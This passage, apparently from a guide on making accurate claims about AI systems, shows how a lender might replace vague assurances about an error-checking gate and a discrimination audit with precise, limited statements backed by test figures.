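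> In tests with known errors, the gate stopped 90% of letters with a wrong figure and 5% of correct letters. About 20% of drafts contain a wrong figure, so we estimate that 2.6% of the letters we send contain one. The gate compares figures with the applicant's file but does not check whether the file is accurate.

A buyer might find 2.6% too high, but can at least compare it with another vendor's figure or ask for a better gate.

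"An independent audit proved that our model does not discriminate" is the hardest of the three to repair, because a test of one feature can't support a conclusion about discrimination in general. If an outside firm ran the 60 paired tests, the lender could say:

> In June 2026, an auditor that we paid sent a random sample of 60 applications to model version 7 twice, with a different postcode on each application the second time. No decision changed. This makes it unlikely that postcodes alone change 5% or more of decisions on similar applications. The auditor did not test other features that may reveal where someone lives, such as their employer or bank branch.

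The lender could pay for more pairs to justify a threshold below 5%, or pay to test the employer and branch. It would still need to repeat the tests before making the same claim about version 8.
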